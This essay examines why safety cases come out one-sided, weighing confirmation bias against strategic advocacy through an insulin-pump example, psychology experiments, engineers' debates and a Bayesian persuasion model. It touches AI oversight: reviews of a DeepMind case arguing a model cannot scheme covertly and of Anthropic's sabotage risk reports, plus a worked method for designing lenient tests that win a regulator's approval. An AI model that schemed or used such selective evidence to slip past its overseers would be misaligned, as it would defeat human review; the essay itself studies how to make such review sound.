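# Why safety cases come out one-sided: cognitive bias or strategic advocacy

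## What a safety case is and how it can come out one-sided

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and a few AI companies have recently begun to write them for their most capable models. Critics complain that these documents are one-sided, meaning that their writers search less for evidence that the system might be dangerous, or give such evidence less weight or space, than an impartial inquiry would.

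Critics disagree about the cause. Some blame the form of a safety case, because an author who starts from the statement "this system is safe" looks for support and tends to find it, whether or not the author gains anything from the answer. Others blame the rewards the author gets if the system is approved. People often mention both causes together. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside examination of a safety case for one of Google's AI models, says in its opening lines that where developers write their own cases, "confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can affect the quality of argument". But these are different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

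### The document and the decision

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer of a system usually writes the safety case, and someone inside or outside the company reviews it. It then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, who typically decides whether the system should be built, deployed, bought or licensed. The paper treats the system as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the most about the system and usually wants it to be used.

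*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a small example, a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The argument's overall conclusion, known as the top-level claim, is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". A design document specifies the pump, and a user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the developer has reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The pump's hazard log has three entries: the patient's blood sugar falls too low, it rises too high, or the patient catches an infection from the device. Hawkins splits the top-level claim into three smaller ones, one for each hazard, and goes on splitting until each claim is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. The claim about low blood sugar, for instance, might rest on bench tests of the dose that the pump delivers.

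Those are the parts Buhl and colleagues list for any safety case: an objective (adequately safe), an argument (hazard by hazard), evidence (the bench tests) and a scope (routine use). In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tried.

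None of this amounts to proof. A reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument is called a defeater. Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion (such as a past failure of a kind that the developer had called impossible), from an undercutting challenge, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion (such as the bench tests having used an older model of the pump). Adverse evidence, which one-sided cases neglect, is any evidence that counts against the top-level claim.

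Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before they can be approved. They found very little research on whether safety cases work, so nobody can say how common one-sided ones are, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. Hawkins lists it among the known weaknesses of current practice, which the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft had highlighted. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion "paper safety", and they worry that AI developers could produce such cases by writing the argument only after the model is finished.

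Safety cases for AI are recent. Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and required a corporate governance body to approve the case before a model's general release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires staff to prepare a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. An internal governance function must accept the remaining risk before the company releases the model and, for some risks, before the company uses it internally in high-risk ways.

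Anthropic, another AI developer, publishes Risk Reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft them, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. Outside review is required only in certain circumstances, chiefly when a report covers very capable models and important information has been redacted from the public version. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they avoided the term "safety case" because they were setting out the level of risk they believed existed, rather than arguing that the company had reached a level fixed in advance. This difference matters because an author who sets out to estimate a risk doesn't start with the conclusion. But company staff still write the reports and company executives still act on them, so Risk Reports could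 also be slanted.

### Where the slant gets in

An author has to choose what evidence to seek, interpret it, and decide what to include in the document. Each step can introduce a different kind of fault.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not examine the platforms on which hired contractors converse with the company's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote in its August report that the February one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic rated the risk very low in February, and now says it was low at that date. The analysis had missed the platforms altogether rather than misread evidence about them. A simple oversight would explain this as well as any bias would, and gaps in a search often present this difficulty.

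Biased interpretation is harder to catch, because none of the evidence is missing. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, recounts a 1977 experiment in which Mahoney asked experts in behaviour modification to review one of five versions of a research manuscript, each with the same method but different results. The experts rated the method more highly when the results suited their own views. Every version also contained a technically important typing mistake, which Mahoney had left in by accident. Reviewers who saw unwelcome results had more reason to read closely, and they were significantly more likely to notice it.

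Slant can also enter when results are reported. MacCoun mentions a pharmaceutical company that blocked publication of a study which had found cheaper generic drugs as effective as its own. The slant came in after the research was done and the conclusion drawn. A reader of the finished document can do almost nothing to guard against this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring, on the presumption that its staff were not "silently omitting the worst of it", which he could not have confirmed by reading the report, however carefully.

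### What the author believes and what the author knows

Writers on safety cases loosely use three terms from psychology and the study of argument to describe someone who writes a one-sided case. Two questions mostly distinguish the terms. Does the author believe the case gives a fair picture of the evidence? Does the author know what is missing from it?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief already in mind. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, Nickerson (1998) describes it as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". A safety case author with this bias believes the case and does not know what is missing from it. Nickerson stresses that people test hypotheses in a lopsided way even when they do not care what the answer is.

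Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that people who want a particular conclusion use the ways of thinking that seem most likely to lead to it, but that they must also be able to construct a justification that seems reasonable. A safety case author who reasons this way believes the case, and may know about unfavourable results but have set them aside for a reason that seems sound.

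Strategic advocacy is knowingly selecting or presenting evidence to win a decision. Nickerson compares the advocate to an attorney, whose job is to make the case for one side and who has no commitment to weighing all the evidence. The advocate knows what is missing and knows that it matters. He or she may still believe the conclusion, but does not believe that the document is a fair account. For example, a developer can be quite sure that the pump is safe and also know that the document leaves out results a regulator would want to see. MacCoun defines advocacy more narrowly, as selective emphasis, and classes outright concealment as fraud. Strategic advocacy here covers both.

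The two questions cannot always distinguish an author who badly wants approval from an indifferent one. Both may fail to think of the dangerous tests, and they would then give the same answers. Nickerson calls both cases confirmation bias, motivated in the first author and unmotivated in the second. MacCoun calls them "hot" and "cold" bias, and accepts an earlier argument by Tetlock and Levi that it is very hard to establish which of the two produced a given judgement. The author's position is not a reliable guide either. MacCoun was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists with tobacco-industry funding acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

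### Ten tests and three authors

In the insulin pump example, ten tests could bear on the claim about low blood sugar. Seven cover normal operation, with a charged battery and a competent user. The other three cover a failing battery, a restart in the middle of a dose and a button pressed twice. The pump would pass the first seven but give too much insulin in each of the other three.

Author A has no stake in the result. When asked to show that the pump is safe, A thinks of what a safe pump does and checks that this one does it. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, which means looking mainly for the events that should occur if the hypothesis is true. A runs the seven tests, stops, and never finds out about the failures.

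Author B runs all ten, sees three failures, understands them and leaves them out, because B wants the pump approved.

Author C wants that too, and also runs all ten. C examines the three failures closely and decides that they are unrepresentative, reasoning that no trained user presses the button twice, that the battery on the test bench was old, and so on. C sincerely believes this and drops the three results as one would drop a spoiled measurement.

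| Author | Thinks the document is fair? | Knows of the three failures? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Confirmation bias |
| B | No | Yes | Strategic advocacy |
| C | Yes | Yes, but discounts them | Motivated reasoning |

All three submit the same document, which reports seven tests and seven passes. A reviewer could not tell from the document which author wrote it. With the laboratory's records, the reviewer could identify A, because A's records contain seven tests and the others' contain ten, but could not tell B from C, who ran the same tests and omitted the same results. To do that, the reviewer would need to know what each of them thought, perhaps from messages to colleagues or from whether they would let their own child use the pump.

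The seven passes are also weaker evidence than they look. Nickerson sets out the standard measure, the likelihood ratio. Write H for the hypothesis and D for the observation; the ratio is

P(D | H) / P(D | not H),

the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true over its probability if the hypothesis is false. An observation bears on the hypothesis only so far as this ratio differs from 1. Let H be "the pump is safe under unusual conditions" and D be "it passed seven tests under normal ones". A pump that is safe under unusual conditions would pass those seven, and so would this one, which is not. The ratio is about 1, and the passes tell a reader next to nothing about failing batteries.

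Whether a reader can infer anything from the missing tests depends on who wrote the document. A would have left out the three extra tests however the pump would have done on them, so A's silence is not evidence about the pump. B would have reported three more passes, so a reader who knew that B wrote the document and had run every test could infer from the silence that the pump had failed. The cause of a slant therefore affects what a decision-maker should conclude, even though the decision-maker cannot identify that cause from the document alone.

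Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the supporting evidence was labelled "threat modelling and examples". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by six outside reviewers, reports that this evidence was a short paragraph of assertion and offers counter-examples. In one, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, though nobody acted covertly. The reviewers had found a gap, even if a defender might reply that an accident is not sabotage. They found it without learning whether Google DeepMind had never thought of such incidents or had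 thought of them and judged them irrelevant.

### One-sided and still right

A one-sided case can have a true conclusion. If the pump had been good enough to pass all ten tests, Author A would still have run the same seven and submitted the same document, but the top-level claim would have been correct. Author C might also be right, if the battery on the bench was faulty. One-sidedness is a fault in how the author handled the evidence, and it doesn't determine whether the pump is safe.

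Reviewers of AI safety documents already have to distinguish a weak argument from a false conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found several of the subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence rested partly on evidence outside the report's argument, namely that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was harsher. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though not that the conclusion was false. A weak argument is also not necessarily one-sided, since an author can search impartially and still reason badly. To show that the pump is dangerous,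 and not just badly argued for, someone has to run the other three tests.

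## The view that the safety claim steers the search for evidence

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases come out one-sided because their authors set out to show that something is safe. Hawkins calls her probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She gives the main statement of the framing account, which holds that starting from a safety claim makes authors search for and interpret evidence one-sidedly, regardless of what they stand to gain. If she is right, the typical author is like Author A, who has no stake in the insulin pump and never thinks of testing it with a failing battery.

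### Leveson's argument

Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about 2011, makes the argument in a few lines. Set out in order, it runs:

1. An author can always produce evidence that a system is safe, whether it is or not.
2. People look for evidence, and interpret it, in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves.
3. The author of a safety case has the goal of showing that the system is safe.
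4. So the author will concentrate on the evidence of safety and build an argument out of it.

She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety, and would prefer that they require developers to follow set processes.

An author can plausibly always find some evidence of safety; even the faulty pump passed seven tests. If authors can write a presentable case for a dangerous pump about as easily as for a safe one, the existence of a case has a likelihood ratio near 1, and a regulator learns almost nothing from it. But Leveson's argument requires the author to find enough evidence to satisfy a reader, and whether that is always possible depends on how much the reader demands.

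The argument depends mostly on the claim about people and their goals, and "goal" is ambiguous. It can mean an assigned task, as when a student is told to argue one side of a debate, or a desired outcome, as when an engineer's bonus depends on approval. The engineer wants the conclusion, so any bias would be motivated reasoning explained by the bonus. The framing account is a separate explanation only if merely being given the task of supporting a claim can bias someone who doesn't care about the answer.

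Whether a safety case sets such a task depends on the kind of safety case. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, notes that definitions vary and restricts the term to an argument for why the system is safe. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, defines a safety case as a set of documents describing the radiological hazards of a site and the measures that prevent harm. An author who follows that wording starts with a list of hazards. But under the same definition the author must also demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so the safety claim still enters the work, though later.

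Leveson argues that reviewers suffer from confirmation bias too, so they can miss the slant in a safety case and fail to prevent the damage it does. In early 2014, engineers and academics on the System Safety mailing list were arguing about a newspaper article on chemical accidents. Leveson (2014) wrote in that thread, titled *NYTimes*, that her concern about confirmation bias "arises here in the review process". Andrew Rae of the University of York took her to mean that a regulator who reads an argument for safety slips into the mindset of the people who wrote it and stops opposing them.

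Leveson's example was a new air traffic control standard that a great many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and vetted. She and her colleagues easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis, and she thought its probabilities were made up. This is weak evidence of confirmation bias. She herself criticises the experts' method for assuming that accidents happen only when components fail, and people with a poor method will miss hazards whatever conclusion they start from.

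A more favourable example in Leveson's slides has a similar problem. Her group made what she calls a "non-advocate" assessment of a new missile defence system that was close to deployment, looking for ways it might launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended. But the group also used a new technique, which Leveson had developed to catch just this sort of fault, so nobody can tell from the episode how much of what they found was due to their goal and how much to the technique.

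### Testing a hypothesis without caring about it

Psychologists have more cleanly separated the effect of the task from the effect of having a stake in the answer. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Peter Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. A typical student would guess "even numbers going up by two", try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times and announce the guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 got it right at their first announcement, though none of them stood to gain from one rule rather than another.

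Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that such students were following a sensible habit that happened to fail in this situation. The students tried sets that fit their guess, which is the positive test strategy that Author A used. Since the true rule covered everything the guess covered and much more, the answer to every such test was "yes", and only a set that broke the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, could have shown them their mistake.

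The habit works well in other situations, especially when someone is looking for something rare. Suppose the pump can operate under 1,000 conditions, of which 20 are dangerous. An engineer lists 20 suspects and gets 10 of them right, so the list contains 10 false alarms and omits 10 real dangers. Testing a condition on the list has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake (10 in 20), while testing one that is not on the list has about a 1% chance (10 in 980).

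Klayman and Ha's general result has the same form. Let p be the share of all conditions that are dangerous, and let the list be equally long, so that it has as many false alarms as omissions. Call that share e. The chance that a test shows the list to be wrong is

e / p for a condition on the list,

e / (1 − p) for a condition off the list.

The first is larger whenever p is less than one half, and dangerous conditions are normally much rarer than that.

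This gives Leveson's argument a mechanism. An engineer who starts from "these conditions are dangerous" and looks for what that hypothesis predicts will test the suspected conditions, and half of those tests will end in an overdose. An engineer with the same habit who starts from "these conditions are safe" will test the other 980 and see a failure about once in a hundred tests. This difference can arise even if neither engineer has a motive to favor one conclusion. Starting from danger has a limited advantage, though, because the 10 dangerous conditions that the engineer never suspected are all among the 980. It won't uncover them unless it also leads the engineer to suspect more conditions.

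Wason's puzzle is a poor model of a safety case because his students' guesses were too narrow, whereas a false safety claim is too broad. If the pump is dangerous in some part of routine use, a positive test, which here means running it in routine conditions and checking that it operates safely, can reveal the danger. Author A could have found the low-battery fault this way. A's mistake was to test only the conditions that come to mind when picturing a pump working properly.

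Changing the question can help people a good deal. Ryan Tweney, Michael Doherty and colleagues repeated Wason's puzzle with several variations in *Strategies of Rule Discovery in an Inference Task* (1980). When they told people to try to disprove their guesses, people tried different sets of numbers but solved the puzzle no more often. When they instead asked people to discover two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all the others, called MED, about 60% got the answer right first time. Later experimenters have found the same improvement but disagree about its cause. This suggests that asking safety case authors to describe "unsafe" as well as "safe" may do more than urging them to be critical, though results from number puzzles may not carry over to engineering.

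A safety case author is usually given a hypothesis, whereas people in Wason's experiment made up their own. Mark Snyder and William Swann (1978) studied how people test a hypothesis they are given in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*. They asked some students to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and others whether the stranger was an introvert. Each student chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Those testing for extraversion mostly chose questions one would ask a known extravert, such as what the person would do to liven up a party, and those testing for introversion mostly chose questions one would ask a known introvert. The pattern persisted when the experimenters offered a money prize for accuracy. When students put their questions to real people, listeners who heard only the answers judged those people to be closer to the hypothesized type, because even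 a shy person can describe how to liven up a party.

An engineer who runs only tests that a safe pump and an unsafe one would both pass is in the same position. However, in *Confirmatory and Diagnosing Strategies in Social Information Gathering* (1982), Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok pointed to a weakness in the experiment. Many of Snyder and Swann's questions took the answer for granted, so students had little chance to show that they could recognise a good test. Trope and Bassok offered questions that differed in how well they told the two kinds of person apart, and people largely preferred the most informative ones, whichever hypothesis they had been given. But a safety case author has to think of informative tests, not just pick them from a list.

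These studies support the premise that a hypothesis can narrow a search even without self-interest. They don't support the stronger idea that people can't search well once they're given a claim.

### Evidence from safety engineering

In the *NYTimes* thread, Matthew Squair (2014) thought that experiments on fault trees came closer to the engineers' situation. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) gave people a tree for a car that won't start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. Some people received a tree with several major branches removed. They should have assigned those failures to the branch marked "all other problems", bringing it to about 47% of the total, but they gave it about 14%. Squair saw no reason why the diagrams in safety cases would affect readers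 differently.

Patrick Graydon (2014) replied in the same thread that nobody in these experiments had been asked to check the tree the way a regulator checks a safety case. Squair answered that experts had missed the gaps too. But the experts, who were car mechanics, had also been asked to estimate causes, so Graydon's objection stands. Neither man mentioned that a fault tree starts from a failure, and people still overlooked what was missing from it. The experiment shows that readers forget what a document leaves out, and this can happen with any document, including one whose author set out to find danger.

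Squair also cited *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), in which William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues reviewed three published safety cases and found evidence omitted from all of them. One case, for European airspace, did not address possible interactions between geographical areas. Another, for a nuclear waste repository in clay, relied on experts to choose which scenarios to study and gave no evidence of which ones they had rejected.

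Omission of key evidence, the fault one would expect if Leveson were right, was not the most common one. In the third case, which concerned reducing the vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe, two reviewers marked 29 fallacies. Sixteen were reasons that did not support the claim, and only one was an omission of key evidence. The count probably understates omissions, because reviewers can see a bad reason on the page but have to think of missing evidence themselves. Still, without a comparable review of documents that make no safety claim, nobody can tell whether the claim caused either kind of fault.

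Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment to test whether the notation used to write a safety argument influences its structure. Goal Structuring Notation, which is widely used, represents the argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. BlackBerry QNX, a software supplier, reports "some evidence" that this notation leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

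Notation matters less than the issue Leveson raised, since two authors could draw quite different diagrams after running the same seven tests. An experimenter could test her claim directly by giving two groups the same faulty pump, asking one group to show that it is safe and the other to find out whether it is, and counting the faults each group found. Hobbs also says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. This claim is much stronger than the published evidence supports.

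Habli and colleagues explain why researchers have tested so little. Assuring a system is expensive, so managers are unlikely to pay to do it twice in different ways, and serious accidents are too rare to supply much data. They propose that researchers write down rival theories of how safety cases affect engineers, including some unflattering ones, and look for intermediate effects. Their worked example compares three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety argument, a log of hazards, and the summary documents that an existing aviation standard calls for. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers came to understand how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety incidents over five years of operation. Such a study would be directly relevant to the framing account, since only one of the three would contain an explicit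 argument for safety.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and researchers for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*. Some worried that manufacturers were free to overlook or omit aspects of safety. The interviewers summarised this concern as "confirmation bias and/or conflicts of interest", without separating the two. But three participants, including both software developers, said that writing a safety case made a team think more rigorously. One safety analyst described asking "But do we have evidence that it is true?" after realising that a step in his argument was only an assumption.

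These impressions are compatible with Leveson's argument. Writing out an argument may help an author find its weak points without helping them notice a hazard it omits. The analyst had noticed a claim without evidence, while Author A's problem was a condition about which A had made no claim.

### The engineers' objections

The mailing list dispute moved to a second thread, on confirmation bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Peter Ladkin (2014), who taught logic at the University of Bielefeld, accused Leveson's side of misusing the term. He defined it in four steps: you believe something, you act as if it were true, you experience the world as if it were true, and for that reason alone you believe it more. His example was a local vicar who cycled fast downhill to church every Sunday, on poor brakes, across a road where cars often sped. No car had ever been there at the wrong moment.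 Ladkin called the vicar's confidence biased because he thought a car could come. If a higher power were in fact protecting the vicar, his belief would be accurate and therefore not biased.

On this definition, confirmation bias has little to do with writing a safety case, and it is hard to call a case biased if its conclusion is true. Leveson correctly replied that psychologists do not define the bias that way. Nickerson's review, for example, treats selective search and interpretation as central to it. Derek Jones (2014) objected in the same thread that a biased person is still biased when the belief turns out to be true. He was also right, because Author A searched badly whether or not the pump was safe.

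So Ladkin's point about words fails, and it wouldn't have refuted Leveson even if it had succeeded. Ladkin accepted that readers may believe a safety case because it is long and because dedicated, honest people worked hard on it. He agreed that this would be a bias "worthy of a name" and only wanted a different name for it.

Ladkin's better objection was that assessors of safety cases face the same things under any regime: documents containing arguments and evidence, and probably a couple of the people who wrote them. Civil aircraft certification isn't usually called a safety case regime, but its assessors read much the same material. If reading an argument for safety biases people, it should bias both groups equally. Ladkin added that he knew companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that he worked with assessors and saw no systematic bias in either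 group.

This does weaken Leveson's claim about review. If she thinks safety cases are worse than the alternatives because they draw reviewers into the author's mindset, she has to explain why the documents reviewers read under the alternatives don't do the same. Tom Ferrell (2014), in the *NYTimes* thread, saw relatively little bias in American aircraft certification but explained it differently. He said that several reviewers check one another's work, and that at least one should be free of cost and schedule pressure. He expected no difference if safety cases became the norm.

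The objection does not address her claim about authors, because the author has already decided which tests to run by the time an assessor opens the file. The fact that some companies submit one case under two regimes adds little to the objection, since an author may have written the case for a safety case regime and then reused it. Ladkin also cited a study and said it had found that confirmation bias played no part in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. But detecting a fallacy means examining an argument that is already on the page. The passed tests in the pump's safety case could support a logical argument about normal use, and a reader could check every step without thinking of the battery.

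Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, said that under any regime a developer presents evidence to a regulator and can be selective about the facts. Leveson answered that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose what to tell the regulator and doesn't leave out the negative evidence. That claim is too strong. A rule that lists a low-battery test will make Author A run it, but when a rule requires a hazard analysis, someone still has to think of the hazards and interpret the results.

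Tracy White, who had written a number of safety cases, described a counter-example involving an emergency door release on a passenger train (White, 2014). An official inquiry into a rail accident at Waterfall, in Australia, had recommended the device, and White initially expected it to make the train safer. White abandoned that claim when the evidence showed that trains with the release carried more risk, and that removing or disabling it would reduce the risk overall.

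If Leveson means that an author who sets out to show safety will always end up showing it, White's experience refutes her. White had stated a claim, already believed it, and had an official recommendation supporting both, but still found the adverse evidence and acted on it. If Leveson means that such authors are more likely to miss adverse evidence, one success is little evidence against her. Successes like White's are also more likely to be reported, because an author who started with the same expectation and never discovered the extra risk would have had nothing to report to the mailing list.

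White added that an author can ignore unfavourable evidence in a safety case just as easily as an unfavourable test result under prescriptive rules, and called this "just dishonesty in both cases". This describes Author B, but Author A has no unfavourable results to ignore. White is probably right that dishonest authors can cheat under either regime, but Leveson's argument was about honest authors.

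In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop Britain's regime for North Sea oil platforms, accepted that confirmation bias is a danger but denied that it counts against safety cases as they are used offshore. He said that British and Australian regulators challenge the documents rigorously because of this danger. He also complained that Leveson had made too little use of a 2003 review of the British regime by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra found good support for the view that the rules had improved how hazards were identified and controlled, and reported that some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before the safety case.

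Leveson and Wilkinson are partly comparing safety cases with different alternatives. A company that has never examined its hazards systematically will find more of them by writing a safety case, even a slanted one, but an impartial inquiry might find still more. Vectra's finding supports requiring a safety case where the alternative is no structured analysis, but it does not show whether starting from the safety claim leads companies to miss hazards.

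Rae tried to sum up the list's disagreements and identified one as scientific: whether an explicit safety argument increases confirmation bias and so makes good review harder. Graydon thought the evidence offered so far was "so weak as to be useless" and wanted a serious, systematic study.

### Safety cases and risk reports for AI

Squair had asked on the list why engineers didn't call the document a "risk case", as the Nimrod inquiry had suggested. He thought the word "safety" reflected the document's role as advocacy. AI researchers have since taken up a similar question. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefers that companies publish "risk reports", partly because of the framing account. It expects safety cases to harm researchers' thinking by putting them "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". One of its other reasons is that companies probably won't be able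 to make strong safety cases for dangerous models, so asking for them would be unproductive.

A commenter on the post doubted that calling the document a risk report would give companies enough incentive to discuss extreme dangers more than they already do.

Redwood Research is worried about researchers who would fail to notice a danger because they were busy arguing for safety, while the commenter imagines researchers who know about a danger and are deciding whether to mention it. A new title won't make the second group more candid, but that doesn't answer Redwood's worry about the first.

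The commenter may still be right about the label. People in Tweney and Doherty's experiments did better after the question changed, but a company could retitle its safety case without changing the question. A team that must show the risk to be "very low" before a model's release has a conclusion to support under any title, unlike a team that must estimate the risk and may report any figure. Graydon saw a related difficulty in Squair's proposal that authors argue a system is unsafe. Somebody must eventually decide that the system is good enough, and to justify that decision the authors would have to explain how they had looked for hazards and dealt with the ones they found, which is roughly what the standard guidance on safety cases already calls for.

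Anthropic already uses the name that Redwood Research prefers, yet it missed the contractors' platforms in its first Risk Report, so the name evidently doesn't guarantee a complete search. The same staff might have missed more if they had been writing a safety case, but nobody has tested this by having two teams assess the same model, with one told to write a risk report and the other a safety case.

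## The view that authors are advocates rewarded for approval

The developer of a system usually pays for its safety case, profits if the regulator approves the system, knows more about it than the regulator does, and chooses which evidence to show. According to the incentive account, these conditions are enough to explain why safety cases are one-sided. An author who stood to gain from approval would slant the document even if it opened with a neutral question, so renaming safety cases "risk reports" would change very little.

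Each of these conditions matters. A developer that gained nothing from approval would have no reason to slant the case. A regulator that knew as much as the developer would notice the slant, and if someone else chose the evidence, the developer could not slant the case.

On this view, the typical author is Author B, who ran all ten tests on the insulin pump and left out the three failures. The Nimrod inquiry found some concealment, but an author can also win approval without hiding anything, by choosing tests that the system is likely to pass.

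### Oil companies that write their own safety cases

After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, American officials came under pressure to copy Britain's system of safety cases for North Sea platforms. The law professor Rena Steinzor argued against copying it in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011).

Under the British system, a platform's operator writes the safety case or hires consultants to write it. Steinzor cites an estimate that the case for a medium-sized production platform runs 390 to 610 pages. The operator must keep reducing risk until the next safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth, and it makes that calculation itself. This gives the operator a reason besides approval to slant the case, because it doesn't have to pay for any measure it can show to be too expensive. American agencies generally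 do their own risk calculations and apply them to a whole industry, and Steinzor found it striking that British regulators handed the job to the companies.

Outsiders can't easily check a safety case. Apart from the consultants, only senior managers, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative may read the whole document. The regulator may also lack the staff to challenge it. The American agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities, and Steinzor did not expect Congress to pay for many more.

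Her main evidence that the British system was failing came from the British regulator, whose staff had inspected 100 offshore installations and judged more than half to be in poor physical condition. The systems that seal the crew's shelter off from gas failed to some degree in 64% of tests.

This is good evidence that operators neglected their platforms after the regulator had accepted their safety cases, but much weaker evidence that they had slanted those cases. The inspectors partly blamed a shortage of skilled staff, which followed job cuts in the 1990s, and Steinzor acknowledges that secrecy prevented her from seeing how companies typically write safety cases. She shows that operators had a motive and an opportunity to slant them, but not that they did so.

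### How to win approval without hiding anything

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents a mathematical model of someone who wants a particular decision and controls what the decision-maker learns. In its main example, a prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report all the results. The judge is perfectly rational and knows the prosecutor wants a conviction. She believes 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants, but the prosecutor can design one that leads her to convict 60%.

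A developer can do the same to a regulator. Suppose the regulator knows that 72 of every 100 systems submitted are safe, and approves a system only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe. With no evidence about a particular system, the regulator would reject it, because its chance of being safe is only 72%. With a perfect test, the regulator would approve the 72 safe systems and reject the other 28.

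The developer instead picks a test that every safe system and 2/7 of the unsafe ones pass, so 8 of the 28 unsafe systems get through.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Pass | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Fail | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Of the 80 systems that pass, 72 (exactly 90%) are safe, so the regulator approves all 80. Compared with a perfect test, the lenient one raises approvals from 72% of systems to 80%, and 8 of the 80 approved systems are unsafe.

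The figure of 2/7 follows from the regulator's standard. Write p for the share of systems that are safe, t for the belief at which the regulator approves, and q for the share of unsafe systems that pass. By Bayes' rule, the regulator's belief after a pass is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The developer wants q to be as large as possible without pushing this belief below t. Setting the belief equal to t gives

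q = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)) = (0.72 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.28) = 2/7.

If the test were any more lenient, a pass would leave the regulator less than 90% confident that the system is safe, and the regulator would approve nothing. The share of systems approved is p/t = 0.72/0.90 = 80%.

A rational regulator does constrain the developer somewhat. Safe and unsafe pumps pass the seven ordinary tests equally often, so offering only those tests would leave the regulator's belief that the pump is safe at 72%, and the developer would win no approvals. To win any, the developer has to offer a test that catches 20 of the 28 unsafe systems.

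Even so, the regulator gains nothing from the test. Insisting on 90% means treating one unsafe approval as nine times as bad as one safe approval is good. The harm from the 8 unsafe approvals (8 × 9 = 72) therefore cancels the benefit of the 72 safe ones, and the regulator would have done just as well by rejecting every system without testing it.

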